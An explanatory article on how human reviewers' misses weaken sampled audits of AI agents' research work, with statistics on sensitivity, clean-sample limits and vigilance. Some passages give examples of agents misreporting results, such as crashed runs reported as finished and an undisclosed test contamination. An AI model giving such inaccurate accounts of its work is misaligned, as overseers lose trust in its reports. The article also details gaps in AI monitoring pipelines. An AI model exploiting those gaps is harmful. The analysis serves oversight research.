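# Reviewer error when humans audit samples of AI research work

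## What is a sampled audit of AI research, and how can the reviewer fail?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, editing files, running programs, reading the output and choosing the next step. AI developers now use agents for research on AI itself. A research action is one recorded step in that work, such as a code change, a training run, an analysis or a written claim. Agents produce far more research actions than a developer's staff can read. One response is a sampled audit, in which people closely examine a random sample of the actions and the developer uses their findings to draw a conclusion about all of them.

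The reviewer is the person who examines a drawn item and either passes or flags it. A flaw is anything in the item that the audit should reveal, whether an honest mistake or misconduct by the agent. Financial auditors have long checked invoices and ledgers this way. The method rests on the assumption that a reviewer who opens a flawed item will see the flaw.

### One claim on its way through an audit

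In an invented example, a developer asks an agent to find out whether a new way of filtering training data makes a small language model better at mathematical word problems. The agent writes the filter, trains a model on the filtered data and tests it on 500 problems. The old model solved 64 percent of them and the new one solves 71 percent, so the agent reports that filtering raises accuracy by seven percentage points.

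The apparent gain comes from test problems that were in the new model's training data. There were 180 of these among the 500 test problems, and the new model got 150 of them right. It got 205 of the 320 unseen problems right, which is 64 percent, the same as the old model. The agent's write-up does not mention the overlap, and the agent may not have looked for it.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. In the invented case, a person supplied the idea and the agent did everything else. The agent's work leaves a trace, which is the full record of what it did, including code, logs and intermediate results. The filter script, the training run, the test and the written claim are separate research actions, and each enters the pool.

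The pool is the list of actions the developer wants to learn about, say 40,000 from one month. It has to be complete, because an action that nobody logged can't be picked. A random number generator then picks 200, with the same chance for each action. That equal chance lets the developer use the 200 to draw conclusions about the rest, and it keeps an agent from knowing in advance which of its actions people will look at. Suppose the claim of a seven-point gain is among the 200.

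A reviewer opens the item and finds a paragraph, a small results table and a link to the trace. To catch the flaw, the reviewer has to follow the link, find the training file, compare it with the test problems and notice the overlap, which might take an hour. Or the reviewer can read the paragraph, see that its numbers agree with the table and pass the item in two minutes. Apart from the verdict, the audit log will look the same either way. The claim is flawed because of a mistake the agent made earlier, when it put the training data together, so a reviewer who gets the claim without the trace has almost no chance of catching it.

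The last step is to estimate how much of the whole pool is flawed. If the reviewers flag 8 of the 200 items, or 4 percent, the estimate for the month is 1,600 flawed actions. The usual 95 percent interval for a sample of this size runs from roughly 2 to 8 percent. If the reviewer passed the contaminated claim, it is one of the 192 items that the developer counts as sound.

### Bad luck in the draw and bad reading

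The developer's 4 percent can be wrong for two reasons, which financial auditors call sampling risk and non-sampling risk. International Standard on Auditing 530, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's rule on audit sampling, defines sampling risk as the risk that an auditor's conclusion from a sample differs from the one the auditor would have reached by applying the same procedure to the whole population. It defines non-sampling risk as the risk of a wrong conclusion for any other reason, such as using an unsuitable procedure, misreading the evidence or failing to recognise a misstatement.

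The 200 draws may include a smaller share of contaminated claims than the whole pool does. This is sampling error. It shrinks if the developer draws 2,000 items, and it disappears if people examine all 40,000 by the same procedure. But if the reviewers never open the training files, they will pass the contaminated claim in a full count just as they did in the sample, and the developer will have a precise figure that is wrong. This is non-sampling error, a wrong audit conclusion caused by how people examined the items rather than by which items were drawn. A bigger sample does not fix it, and may make it worse if the same staff have to review more items in the same week.

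Sample sizes are usually planned to account only for chance in which items are drawn. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that independent examiners question researchers about work they did with AI, to see whether anyone understands it. They calculate how many randomly chosen audits are needed to detect at least one failure. If a share *p* of the contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random draws include a failing one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 5 percent, 45 audits give a 90 percent chance and 90 audits give 99 percent. With a rate of 25 percent, 9 and 17 audits are enough to reach the same chances. The formula correctly gives the chance of drawing a failing contribution, but this equals the chance of detecting one only if the examiner never misses a failure. Real examiners miss some,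 so more audits are needed.

ISA 530 also treats the two directions of error differently. Auditors worry most about concluding that the books are in order when they are not, since that can lead to a wrong opinion. The opposite mistake mostly leads to extra work, which tends to reveal the mistake. Similarly, if a reviewer flags a sound experiment, a colleague will look into it and find that the data were clean, but nobody has a reason to recheck the contaminated claim once the reviewer has passed it.

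### Counting the reviewer's errors

Measuring how well the reviewers did requires knowing which items contained flaws. Suppose an infallible checker examined the same 200 items and found flaws in ten, including the contaminated claim. Every item then falls into one of four cells.

| | Item has a flaw | Item is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer flags it** | 6 (found) | 2 (false alarms) | 8 |
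| **Reviewer passes it** | 4 (missed) | 188 (rightly passed) | 192 |
| **Total** | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The flaw rate is the share of actions that contain a flaw, which is 10 out of 200, or 5 percent, in the sample. The purpose of the audit is to estimate this rate for the pool. Sensitivity is the share of flawed actions that the reviewer flags, here 6 out of 10, or 60 percent. The miss rate is the share of flawed actions that the reviewer passes, here 4 out of 10, or 40 percent. It equals one minus sensitivity. Specificity is the share of sound actions that the reviewer passes, here 188 out of 190, or about 99 percent.

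When flaws are rare, the share of correct verdicts gives a developer almost no information about whether the reviewers can find them. The four misses are only 2 percent of all 200 items, but they are 40 percent of the 10 flawed ones. These reviewers gave the right verdict on 194 items, or 97 percent. Someone who passed all 200 without opening any would be right on 190, or 95 percent, with a sensitivity of zero.

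A reviewer's sensitivity also depends on the type of flaw. The six items that the reviewers caught might all be crashed runs that an agent had reported as finished, which anyone can see from the last line of a log. The four they missed might all be contaminated tests. Their sensitivity would then be 100 percent for crashed runs and 0 percent for contaminated tests, and the overall figure of 60 percent would describe neither.

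A real audit gives only the right-hand column of the table, the 8 and the 192. Nobody has an infallible checker, so filling in the other cells requires another method, such as planting flaws whose location the organisers know or comparing reviewers who worked independently.

### How much agents do, and how much of it people read

By late 2026 agents were doing a large part of the work at the leading developers. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. Anthropic also grades its research and development work by how much its model, Claude, does. As of August 2026 Claude "leads" 26 percent of that work, meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the output. It is at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work. Bodkin and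 colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve the work without understanding the result.

These figures are shares, and public counts of actions are hard to find. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) hints at the scale. A language model monitored at least 10 percent of the code edits and commands that the company's coding agent produced for most employees, and it raised about 10,000 flags a week. The agent must have taken many times more actions than that.

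People read much less than this. The best-known figure is 30 summaries a week at Anthropic, which Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* gives as the number that humans get through. The article was reporting on *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), which took the number from Anthropic's April 2026 risk update for its model Claude Mythos Preview. In the update, the figure describes one step in a chain. Automated monitors flag some of the agents' transcripts, a second stage discards 95 percent of the flags, and a summarising tool then gives a researcher around 30 transcript summaries a week. Anthropic states in the same document that its researchers manually review about 50 trajectories a week, a trajectory being the whole run of an agent's steps on a task.

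The figure of thirty was accurate, but it counts machine-written summaries and understates how many transcripts people opened. In February, people opened about 20 transcripts a week in addition to the summaries. The latest figure, from August, is about 50 a week, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is. The number may have changed again, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending the monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

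Those fifty are also the ones the monitors rank as most worrying, not a random sample. The monitors look for signs of dangerous intent or recklessness, so an honest mistake like the contaminated test would probably never reach the researchers. Some dramatic accidents did not reach them either. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake, and that the monitors flagged both incidents but the later stage did not pass them on to a person. This kind of review can find individual incidents, but it cannot be used to estimate the share of all actions that contain a flaw.

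Anthropic did something closer to a sampled audit while training and evaluating the same model. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts to check the AI systems that scored them. Anthropic reports that the researchers chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on a model's score. They found few important misses by the scoring systems, though that count leaves out anything the researchers themselves overlooked.

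People also read agents' work in other settings, mainly when they review code before it enters a shared codebase. At Anthropic, reviewers read most of the nontrivial code for model development and infrastructure but only some research code, which often never gets merged. This review is also slow, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes it as the new constraint on the company's pace. Anthropic reported in February that a majority of users let the coding agent make code changes and run simple commands without asking them as it works.

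An automated monitor covers about 99.9 percent of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, and Carlucci and colleagues cite roughly 1,000 moderately serious escalations over five months. They do not say how many records a person reads from start to finish, but statements from staff suggest the number is low. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. A pseudonymous colleague recalled that people were still reading it one or one and a half model generations earlier.

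Least is known about how well human reviewers catch problems. Anthropic tests its automated monitors and publishes the results. The February supervisor, for example, caught 91 percent of 187 artificial attack records. But the company states that it did not evaluate how well the human investigations that follow a flag catch a misbehaving model. Chan and colleagues say there is little data on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. In the terms of the table above, the human reviewer's sensitivity is unknown.

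### Four causes of a miss

A reviewer might open the contaminated claim and still pass it for four main reasons. Their attention can fade over a long session in which nearly every item is sound. If the queue grows faster than the hours available, they may start rubber-stamping, or approving items without examining them enough to find a flaw. They may also show automation bias, relying on the agent's confident account of a seven-point gain instead of checking the training file themselves. Finally, they may not know enough about this kind of experiment to suspect that the training and test data overlap.

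## How much do missed errors weaken an audit's conclusion?

A missed flaw affects the audit's arithmetic in the same way whether the reviewer was tired, rushed, too trusting or not expert enough. The effect depends only on the sample size *n*, the flaw rate *p* and the reviewer's sensitivity *s*.

### The chance of finding at least one flaw

A random draw finds a flaw only if the drawn item has one, which happens with probability *p*, and the reviewer then flags it, which happens with probability *s*. The chance of both is *s*·*p*, so the draw finds nothing with probability 1 − *s*·*p*. If the draws are independent, all *n* of them find nothing with probability (1 − *s*·*p*)ⁿ. The chance that the audit finds at least one flaw is therefore

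1 − (1 − *s*·*p*)ⁿ.

If the reviewer is perfect, *s* equals 1 and this becomes the formula that Bodkin and colleagues use. The 45 audits planned for a failure rate of 5 percent then give a 90 percent chance of detecting at least one failure. If the examiners recognise only half of the failures, that chance falls to 68 percent, and raising it back to 90 percent takes 91 audits.

Flaws may be much rarer than that. Suppose that 200 of the month's 40,000 research actions, or 0.5 percent, are flawed and that reviewers examine 600. The sample will contain three flawed actions on average. A perfect reviewer would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. That chance falls to 78 percent at a sensitivity of 0.5 and 34 percent at 0.136. At 0.136, the developer would need a sample of about 4,400 actions to restore the 95 percent chance. These sensitivities are illustrative. The 0.136 comes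 from research on fading attention and rare errors, which the next section covers, and not from people reviewing AI research.

Some new audit methods still assume a perfect reviewer. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a way to control the whole pipeline's errors while sending as few AI decisions as possible to an auditor. The method assumes that the auditor corrects every error in the decisions they review, so errors remain only in unaudited decisions. With a sensitivity of 0.5, half of the errors in the audited decisions would remain as well.

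### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the reviewers examine 600 items and find no flaws. The true flaw rate could be zero, but it could also be higher, with the flawed items either outside the sample or in it and missed. The usual way to put a limit on it is to ask how high the rate could be before a clean result would have less than a 5 percent chance of happening. That means solving (1 − *s*·*p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p*. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is close to

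*p* = 3 / (*n*·*s*).

With *s* = 1 this is the "rule of three", which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can still have a complication rate of up to 3 percent. The surgeon can usually tell when a patient has had the complication, but a reviewer may miss a flaw in an experiment, and dividing by *s* allows for that.

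| Sensitivity | Chance that 600 items reveal a flaw, if 0.5% are flawed | Items needed for a 95% chance | Highest flaw rate after 600 clean items | The same, in a pool of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 600 | 0.5% | 200 actions |
| 0.5 | 78% | 1,200 | 1.0% | 400 actions |
| 0.136 | 34% | 4,400 | 3.7% | about 1,500 actions |

In both formulas, the result depends almost entirely on the product *n*·*s*. Reviewing 600 items with a sensitivity of 0.136 gives about as much assurance as reviewing 82 items perfectly. If a developer reports "600 items, no flaws" without giving a sensitivity, readers can't calculate that product.

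The same rule determines how many audits it takes to decide that a kind of work no longer needs review. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), checking an AI's drafts stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85 percent contain an error. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is that low takes 352 audited drafts with no errors found. This assumes the audits are accurate, and auditors who catch only half of the errors would need about 700 such drafts.

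### Thirty papers from an automated meta-analysis

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a pipeline of AI agents that does research nearly on its own. The agents carried out a meta-analysis of how well people perform with AI, statistically pooling the results of many studies. They screened the abstracts of 15,495 records and kept 2,403. They then assessed those papers in full, kept 420, and extracted 1,955 effect sizes.

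After the first full run, the three researchers reviewed 30 papers at each of the screening, full-text review and extraction steps. They call this a sanity check and give no count of errors, so it provides no number for the formula. They also built a checking agent on a different company's model, and the agent drew its own random 30 papers at each step. At extraction, it compared the figures field by field and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size.

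For a sample this small, the exact limit is 9.5 percent, slightly below the 10 percent from the rule of three. Even if the checking agent never misses a wrong figure, about 40 of the 420 papers could contain one. If it catches half of the wrong figures, the limit is 19 percent, or 80 papers. At a sensitivity of 0.136, the limit would be 70 percent, and the check would rule out very little. Nobody has measured the checking agent's sensitivity. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that models from different families may make similar errors, and the checking agent would miss any error it shares with the pipeline.

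At the earlier steps, the checking agent agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions and 83 percent of the full-text decisions. All the full-text disagreements were over papers it could not open, so about five of those 30 decisions were not really checked. At screening, the agents rejected roughly 13,000 records. If 1 percent of those rejections were wrong, about 130 papers never reached full-text review. Even a perfect reviewer would find at least one of them in a sample of 30 rejected records only 26 percent of the time. The researchers say larger, independent audits are needed, including audits for missed papers.

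### Correcting the count when reviewers flag something

When reviewers do flag items, the developer can estimate the flaw rate as well as limit it. The flagged share *f* is made up of flaws that the reviewers found and sound items that they flagged by mistake. With *c* for specificity,

*f* = *s*·*p* + (1 − *c*)·(1 − *p*),

and solving for the flaw rate gives

*p* = (*f* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

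Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, proposed this correction for medical tests after showing that the share of positive results is a poor estimate of how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to language models that grade other models' answers.

Suppose reviewers flag 18 of 600 items, or 3 percent, with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.99. The corrected rate is 0.02 / 0.49, or about 4.1 percent. The sample then contains about 24 flawed items, of which the reviewers found 12 and missed 12. The other six flags are false alarms.

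The result depends heavily on the specificity, which the developer can only estimate. The same 18 flags give a flaw rate of 5.1 percent if the specificity is 0.995, 2.1 percent if it is 0.98, and zero if it is 0.97, because at that level false alarms alone would explain every flag. Even if both error rates were known exactly, the 95 percent interval around the 4.1 percent estimate would run from 1.3 to 6.9 percent. If the developer had measured them on 50 flawed and 200 sound items, the interval would run from about zero to 8 percent.

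Rarer flaws make this worse. If the true rate is 0.5 percent, an audit of 600 items should produce seven or eight flags, with only one or two of them real. The number of false alarms varies by more than that from sample to sample, so in over a third of such audits the corrected rate is zero or negative, which is useless as an estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction for a classifier that marks pairs of review comments as similar, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. When the classifier marks fewer than 3.2 percent of the pairs, the corrected rate would be negative, so the researchers have to set it to zero.

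*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, uses data from a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3 percent) were positive. Correcting for test errors lowers the estimate to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to nearly 10 percent. About four fifths of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity, which is based on 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

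Low sensitivity also makes the corrected rate more uncertain, because it shrinks the correction's denominator, *s* + *c* − 1. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the variance of the corrected rate grows as 1/(*s* + *c* − 1)². With a specificity of 0.99, the standard error is about twice that of the raw rate at a sensitivity of 0.5, and about eight times at 0.136. Fiedler also cites earlier work in epidemiology which found that the corrected rate can be further from the truth, on average, than the raw rate.

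A perfect score on a small test also leaves the reviewers' sensitivity uncertain. Reviewers who catch all ten known flaws in a test could still be missing a quarter of such flaws in general, by the same reasoning that puts an upper limit on the flaw rate after a clean sample. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) therefore treats a measured sensitivity of one as uncertain and carries that uncertainty through to the result. In its comparison of language-model behaviour, the corrected interval then included zero, and the researchers concluded that the comparison could not support a headline claim.

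### False alarms and small pools

Veterinary authorities have long faced a similar problem. To export animals, a country may have to show that its herds are free of a disease by testing a sample of animals with a blood test that is sometimes wrong. Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, objected that most surveys assumed a perfect test, an infinite population, or both. They called these assumptions "virtually always invalid" and published a formula that needs neither.

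In audit terms, the pool has *N* items, of which *D* are flawed, and reviewers examine *n* of them. The formula adds up every way of getting exactly *k* flags:

P(*k* flags) = Σ P(*j* flawed items in the sample) × P(*k* flags, given *j* flawed and *n* − *j* sound items), summed over *j*.

The number of flawed items drawn, *j*, follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing from a finite pool without putting anything back. The reviewer then flags each flawed item with probability *s* and each sound one with probability 1 − *c*.

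Since sound items can produce flags too, the planner chooses both a sample size and a cutpoint, the largest number of flags that still counts as a clean result. Green describes the search for both in *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing*. The program starts with a cutpoint of zero and finds the smallest sample in which the number of positive tests would exceed the cutpoint often enough if the disease were present at a chosen rate. It then checks whether a healthy herd would stay within the cutpoint often enough. If not, it raises the cutpoint by one and looks for a larger sample.

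If a disease infects at least 30 percent of a herd and the test for it has 98 percent sensitivity and specificity, testing a herd of 265 animals requires a sample of 14 and a cutpoint of one. A single positive result does not count against the herd, because 14 healthy animals would give at least one false positive a quarter of the time. Ausvet's *FreeCalc* does these calculations online.

For AI research, the pool's finite size matters mostly when the pool is small. In a pool of 40,000, drawing without replacement barely changes the 4,400 items calculated above. But suppose a project has 400 actions, two of them flawed, and reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.5 examine all 400. They miss both flaws a quarter of the time, so even a full review has only a 75 percent chance of finding a flaw, and no sample can reach 95 percent. Green's program stops with an error message in cases like this.

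False alarms can increase the required sample size even more than misses do. With a flaw rate of 0.5 percent and a sensitivity of 0.5, about 1,200 items are enough if someone resolves every false alarm. If nobody does, and the specificity is 0.99, auditors have to distinguish a flag rate of 1.25 percent from the 1 percent that a flawless pool would produce. That takes roughly 20,000 items for 95 percent reliability in both directions. Green likewise finds that a drop in specificity increases the required sample size more than a drop in sensitivity does.

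So a developer should have a second person confirm each flag before counting it. But the second person can be wrong too. APHIS, the animal-health agency of the US Department of Agriculture, warns that a testing protocol with near-perfect specificity will have lower sensitivity, and that the sample-size calculation has to use the sensitivity of the whole protocol. If reviewers flag half of the flawed items and the second person upholds 80 percent of those flags, *s* for the whole process is 0.4.

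### Flaws that the reviewers cannot find

All of these formulas use a single sensitivity, although sensitivity differs by type of flaw. In an experiment by Lijo, AI reviewers checked short financial briefs that contained one wrong figure. They caught 89 percent of the errors in which the figure belonged to another company, and 44 to 67 percent of the other kinds.

An average catch rate is good enough for estimating a limit on the overall flaw rate if the pool contains the same mix of flaws as the test that produced the average, but not for limiting the rate of any one kind of flaw. Suppose reviewers catch every crashed run and no contaminated tests, so they score 0.5 on a test with equal numbers of each. If they find no flaws in 600 items, they can conclude that at most 0.5 percent of the actions are crashed runs reported as finished. They can't set a limit for contaminated tests, even after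 examining 6,000 items, because 3/(*n*·*s*) has no finite value when *s* is zero.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand and the automated pass-or-fail gate meant to catch its bad conversations. In one batch, the gate passed all 100 conversations, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. A language model had been scoring the conversations and often noted the problems, but its scores were not connected to the gate, which reacted only to crashes and a few fixed rules. Across two larger sets, the model wrote a note about quality on 269 conversations in which the agent had responded, and the gate passed them all. The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot recover the true flaw rate from such a result, because with no flags it gives an estimate of zero or less.

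The formulas also assume that misses are independent, which is doubtful when the same people review everything. Suppose a review team has a 50 percent chance of knowing to compare training data with test data, and that it catches every contaminated test if it knows and none if it doesn't. The average sensitivity is still 0.5, but the chance that 600 items reveal a flaw falls from 78 percent to 48 percent, and a larger sample can never raise it above 50 percent.

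A reviewer's sensitivity measured on one agent's work may not hold for another's. Fiedler had one language model, Mistral Large, grade the biology answers of two others. Mistral's sensitivity plus its specificity, minus one, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09, close to guessing, for the other's. A developer who tests reviewers with planted errors, as inspectors do in other fields, would have to repeat the test when the agents change.

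### More items, or more time on each

A developer with extra reviewing hours can draw more items or examine each one more carefully. The strength of a clean result depends on *n*·*s*, so the better choice is whichever raises that product more. Doubling the time per item is better only if it more than doubles the sensitivity, because the same hours could have doubled the sample.

Extra time often helps careful readers only a little. In *Computed tomographic colonography*, radiologists looking for growths in bowel scans spent about 30 minutes on a normal scan, and those who took 16 percent longer had a detection rate only about 1 percent higher. This compares different radiologists, so it doesn't prove what any one of them would gain by slowing down, but it suggests that the extra time would be better spent on more scans.

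Lijo's experiment also suggests that short checks spread over many briefs catch more errors than a full check of one. AI reviewers checked briefs of nine figures each and could look up a limited number of lines in the companies' accounts. They caught 32 percent of the errors with one lookup, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. Nine lookups spread over nine flawed briefs would catch about 2.9 errors on average, compared with one if all nine were used on a single flawed brief. The experiment used 25 flawed briefs at each lookup limit, and opening another brief took the reviewers no extra effort.

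A person who opens an unfamiliar experiment first has to work out what the agent was trying to do. A formula that Lijo borrows from search theory helps show the effect. It gives the chance of finding a flaw within *t* minutes as 1 − e^(−*t*/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. The table applies it to 20 hours of reviewing, with κ set at 10 minutes for illustration. The last two columns give *n*·*s*, the number of perfectly reviewed items that would give the same assurance.

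| Minutes examining each item | Sensitivity | *n*·*s* with no time to get oriented | *n*·*s* with 5 minutes to get oriented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 109 (600 items) | 31 (171 items) |
| 9 | 59% | 79 (133 items) | 51 (86 items) |
| 30 | 95% | 38 (40 items) | 33 (34 items) |

If reviewers need no orientation before examining an item, they use their time best by looking at each one as briefly as possible, because the first minutes of examination are the most productive. If each item requires five minutes of orientation, about nine minutes of examination is best, and both skimming and exhaustive reading do much worse.

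This assumes that a flaw could turn up at any moment, including the first minute. The contaminated test in the invented audit is different, because the reviewer can't detect the flaw until they have compared the two sets of data. If that takes an hour, reviewing 600 items for two minutes each will never reveal it. The same 20 hours would be enough for 20 full examinations. If 0.5 percent of the items had this flaw, there would be about a 10 percent chance that those 20 included one. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 600 hours of review, or 15 weeks of full-time work for one person.

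## Do reviewers miss more as a session goes on and errors stay rare?

The formulas use a fixed value for a reviewer's sensitivity, but psychologists have found two reasons it may change. People who watch for something over a long period tend to detect less of it as time passes (the vigilance decrement). People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect), and this can happen even at the start of a session. An audit of AI research is prone to both problems because a reviewer may spend a whole day on items that are nearly all sound.

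### Poorer judgement or a higher threshold

A reviewer who starts to catch a smaller share of flawed items may have become worse at telling them from sound ones, or may see the difference as well as before but want stronger evidence before flagging anything. Signal detection theory, a statistical model of yes-or-no judgements on uncertain evidence, separates these possibilities.

In the model, every item gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Flawed items look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, because a sound experiment can look odd and a contaminated test can look ordinary. The reviewer flags whatever looks more suspicious than some threshold. The distance between the two averages, counted in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), and it measures how well the reviewer can tell the groups apart. Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", which is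 confusing, because the share of flawed items that a reviewer flags depends on the threshold as well as on d′. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, and the threshold lies *t* standard deviations above the average sound item, then

share of flawed items flagged = Φ(d′ − *t*)

share of sound items flagged = 1 − Φ(*t*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

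The reviewers in the invented audit flagged 6 of 10 flawed items and 2 of 190 sound ones, which gives a threshold of about 2.3 and a d′ of about 2.6. The table shows the effects of raising the threshold by half a standard deviation and, separately, lowering d′ by the same amount.

| | d′ | Threshold *t* | Flawed items flagged, of 10 | Sound items flagged, of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.56 | 2.31 | 6 | 2 |
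| Threshold rises | 2.56 | 2.81 | 4 | 0.5 |
| d′ falls | 2.06 | 2.31 | 4 | 2 |

With either change, the reviewers catch four errors instead of six. They raise an average of 0.5 false alarms if their threshold has risen and 2 if their d′ has fallen, but an audit of 200 items is far too small to tell these averages apart. The difference matters to the developer because reviewers whose threshold has risen can catch six again by returning to the old threshold, with two false alarms as before. Reviewers whose d′ has fallen would have to lower their threshold to catch six, and would then raise about seven false alarms.

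A reviewer may also stop looking for a while. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, points out that a spell of inattention removes both correct detections and false alarms. In the data, this is hard to distinguish from a higher threshold combined with a lower d′.

### What laboratory experiments found

Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiments began this line of research. Participants watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. They detected fewer double steps over time, and the drop was clear after the first half hour. The same drop appeared when the targets were sounds. Urging people to pay attention made no difference, but a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the drop.

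Psychologists have argued since 1963 about whether the drop comes from d′ or from the threshold. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that time on task raised their participants' threshold but did not change d′, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague, using a different clock task, found that d′ fell. See and colleagues (1995) conducted a meta-analysis of 42 studies covering 138 conditions and found that d′ fell in the vast majority of the conditions. The average effect size was 0.71, meaning that the gap between the first and last periods was about seven tenths of the typical random variation in the scores. They concluded that people often lose some of their ability to tell targets from non-targets.

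Very few of those conditions resemble an audit. See and colleagues sorted them by how fast the events came, whether people had to compare each event with a remembered standard, and whether the events were simple sensations, such as a flash, or symbols, such as digits. A reviewer of AI research reads symbols at a slow pace. Only 4 of the 138 conditions combined symbols with a low event rate. One showed no loss of d′, and the other three had an average effect of 0.78. A "low" rate can still be much faster than an audit. Raja Parasuraman, whose classification See and colleagues extended, used 15 events a minute as the slow rate in one experiment. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each item sees one item in the time that experiment presented 30 events.

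Thomson and colleagues later objected that many apparent losses of d′ are an artefact. In an easy task, people raise almost no false alarms, so the rate has no room to fall when they become more cautious. Detections drop while false alarms stay near zero, and the calculation shows a false loss of d′. To test this, they had people watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. One group also saw decoys, the names of creatures without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. Comparing responses to the animals and the decoys showed that the threshold had risen over time and d′ had not changed. Klein and Feltmate accept that a floor on false alarms can create a spurious loss, but they don't think this justifies rejecting the loss in every kind of task.

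Researchers also disagree about what causes the decrement. In one family of theories, monitoring is hard work that uses up a limited supply of mental resources. In another, the work is too monotonous to keep the mind occupied, so attention drifts to other thoughts. Mackworth's telephone call fits boredom better than depletion, since answering a call is not much of a rest, but the half-hour break fits both. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, another 2025 review, describes a related view in which people lose motivation and become more cautious about responding, while their ability to perceive stays the same. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover all the findings.

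Another theory links the decrement to the rarity of targets. People may start a session expecting more targets than there are, then respond less often until their response rate matches the actual target rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this. An experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) also fits. Participants saw a row of six disks every two seconds and looked for rows in which one disk was slightly larger. The share of such rows varied from 2 to 36 percent. Over the session, the threshold for reporting a target rose a little, more so when targets were rare, and d′ stayed the same.

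### Inspectors and mammogram readers at work

Two large field studies looked for a decline among people doing their normal jobs, and only one found it. Ibanez and Toffel, in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analysed 12,017 food-safety inspections of restaurants and similar businesses in Alaska and two counties elsewhere in the United States. Their statistical model compares visits by the same inspector to the same establishment. Inspectors cited 3.73 percent fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day, or about 14 percent fewer after four hours.

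The decline was smaller for critical violations, which contribute most directly to illness: 2.9 percent an hour, compared with 4.3 percent for other violations. The 2.9 percent estimate is also less certain. Ibanez and Toffel's earlier *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017) attributes the pattern to physical and mental fatigue, and reports that inspectors were not simply visiting cleaner establishments later in the day.

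Part of the explanation is that inspectors spent less time on later visits. Visits averaged about an hour and were 3.1 percent shorter for each hour the inspector had already worked that day. Inspectors also cited 5 percent fewer violations when a visit might run past the usual end of their day. They finished those visits faster but found violations at about the same pace, which suggests they were hurrying to go home more than failing to notice violations. However, the study has no independent record of what was wrong in each kitchen. Some of the missing citations may be marginal cases that a fresh inspector would have written up and a tired one let go, so the figures cannot distinguish a higher threshold for citing violations from poorer judgement.

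In England, two people read each woman's screening mammograms, usually in batches of about 40 women. If readers tire during a batch and both read it in the same order, both will be tired when they reach the last women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether reading in opposite orders would help. Their trial covered 1,194,147 women, 360 readers and 46 screening centres, and a computer randomly assigned the reading order for each batch. The readers found cancer in 0.88 percent of the women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87 percent when they worked in the same order, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

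Readers did not measurably miss more cancers as they worked through a batch, so the change of order had no decline to correct. In an exploratory analysis, the odds that an individual reader would find a cancer were almost the same for the fortieth woman in a batch as for the first (odds ratio 0.99, 95 percent interval 0.93 to 1.05). The share of women whom a reader wanted to call back for more tests fell from 6.4 to 4.6 percent, so readers raised fewer false alarms as they went along.

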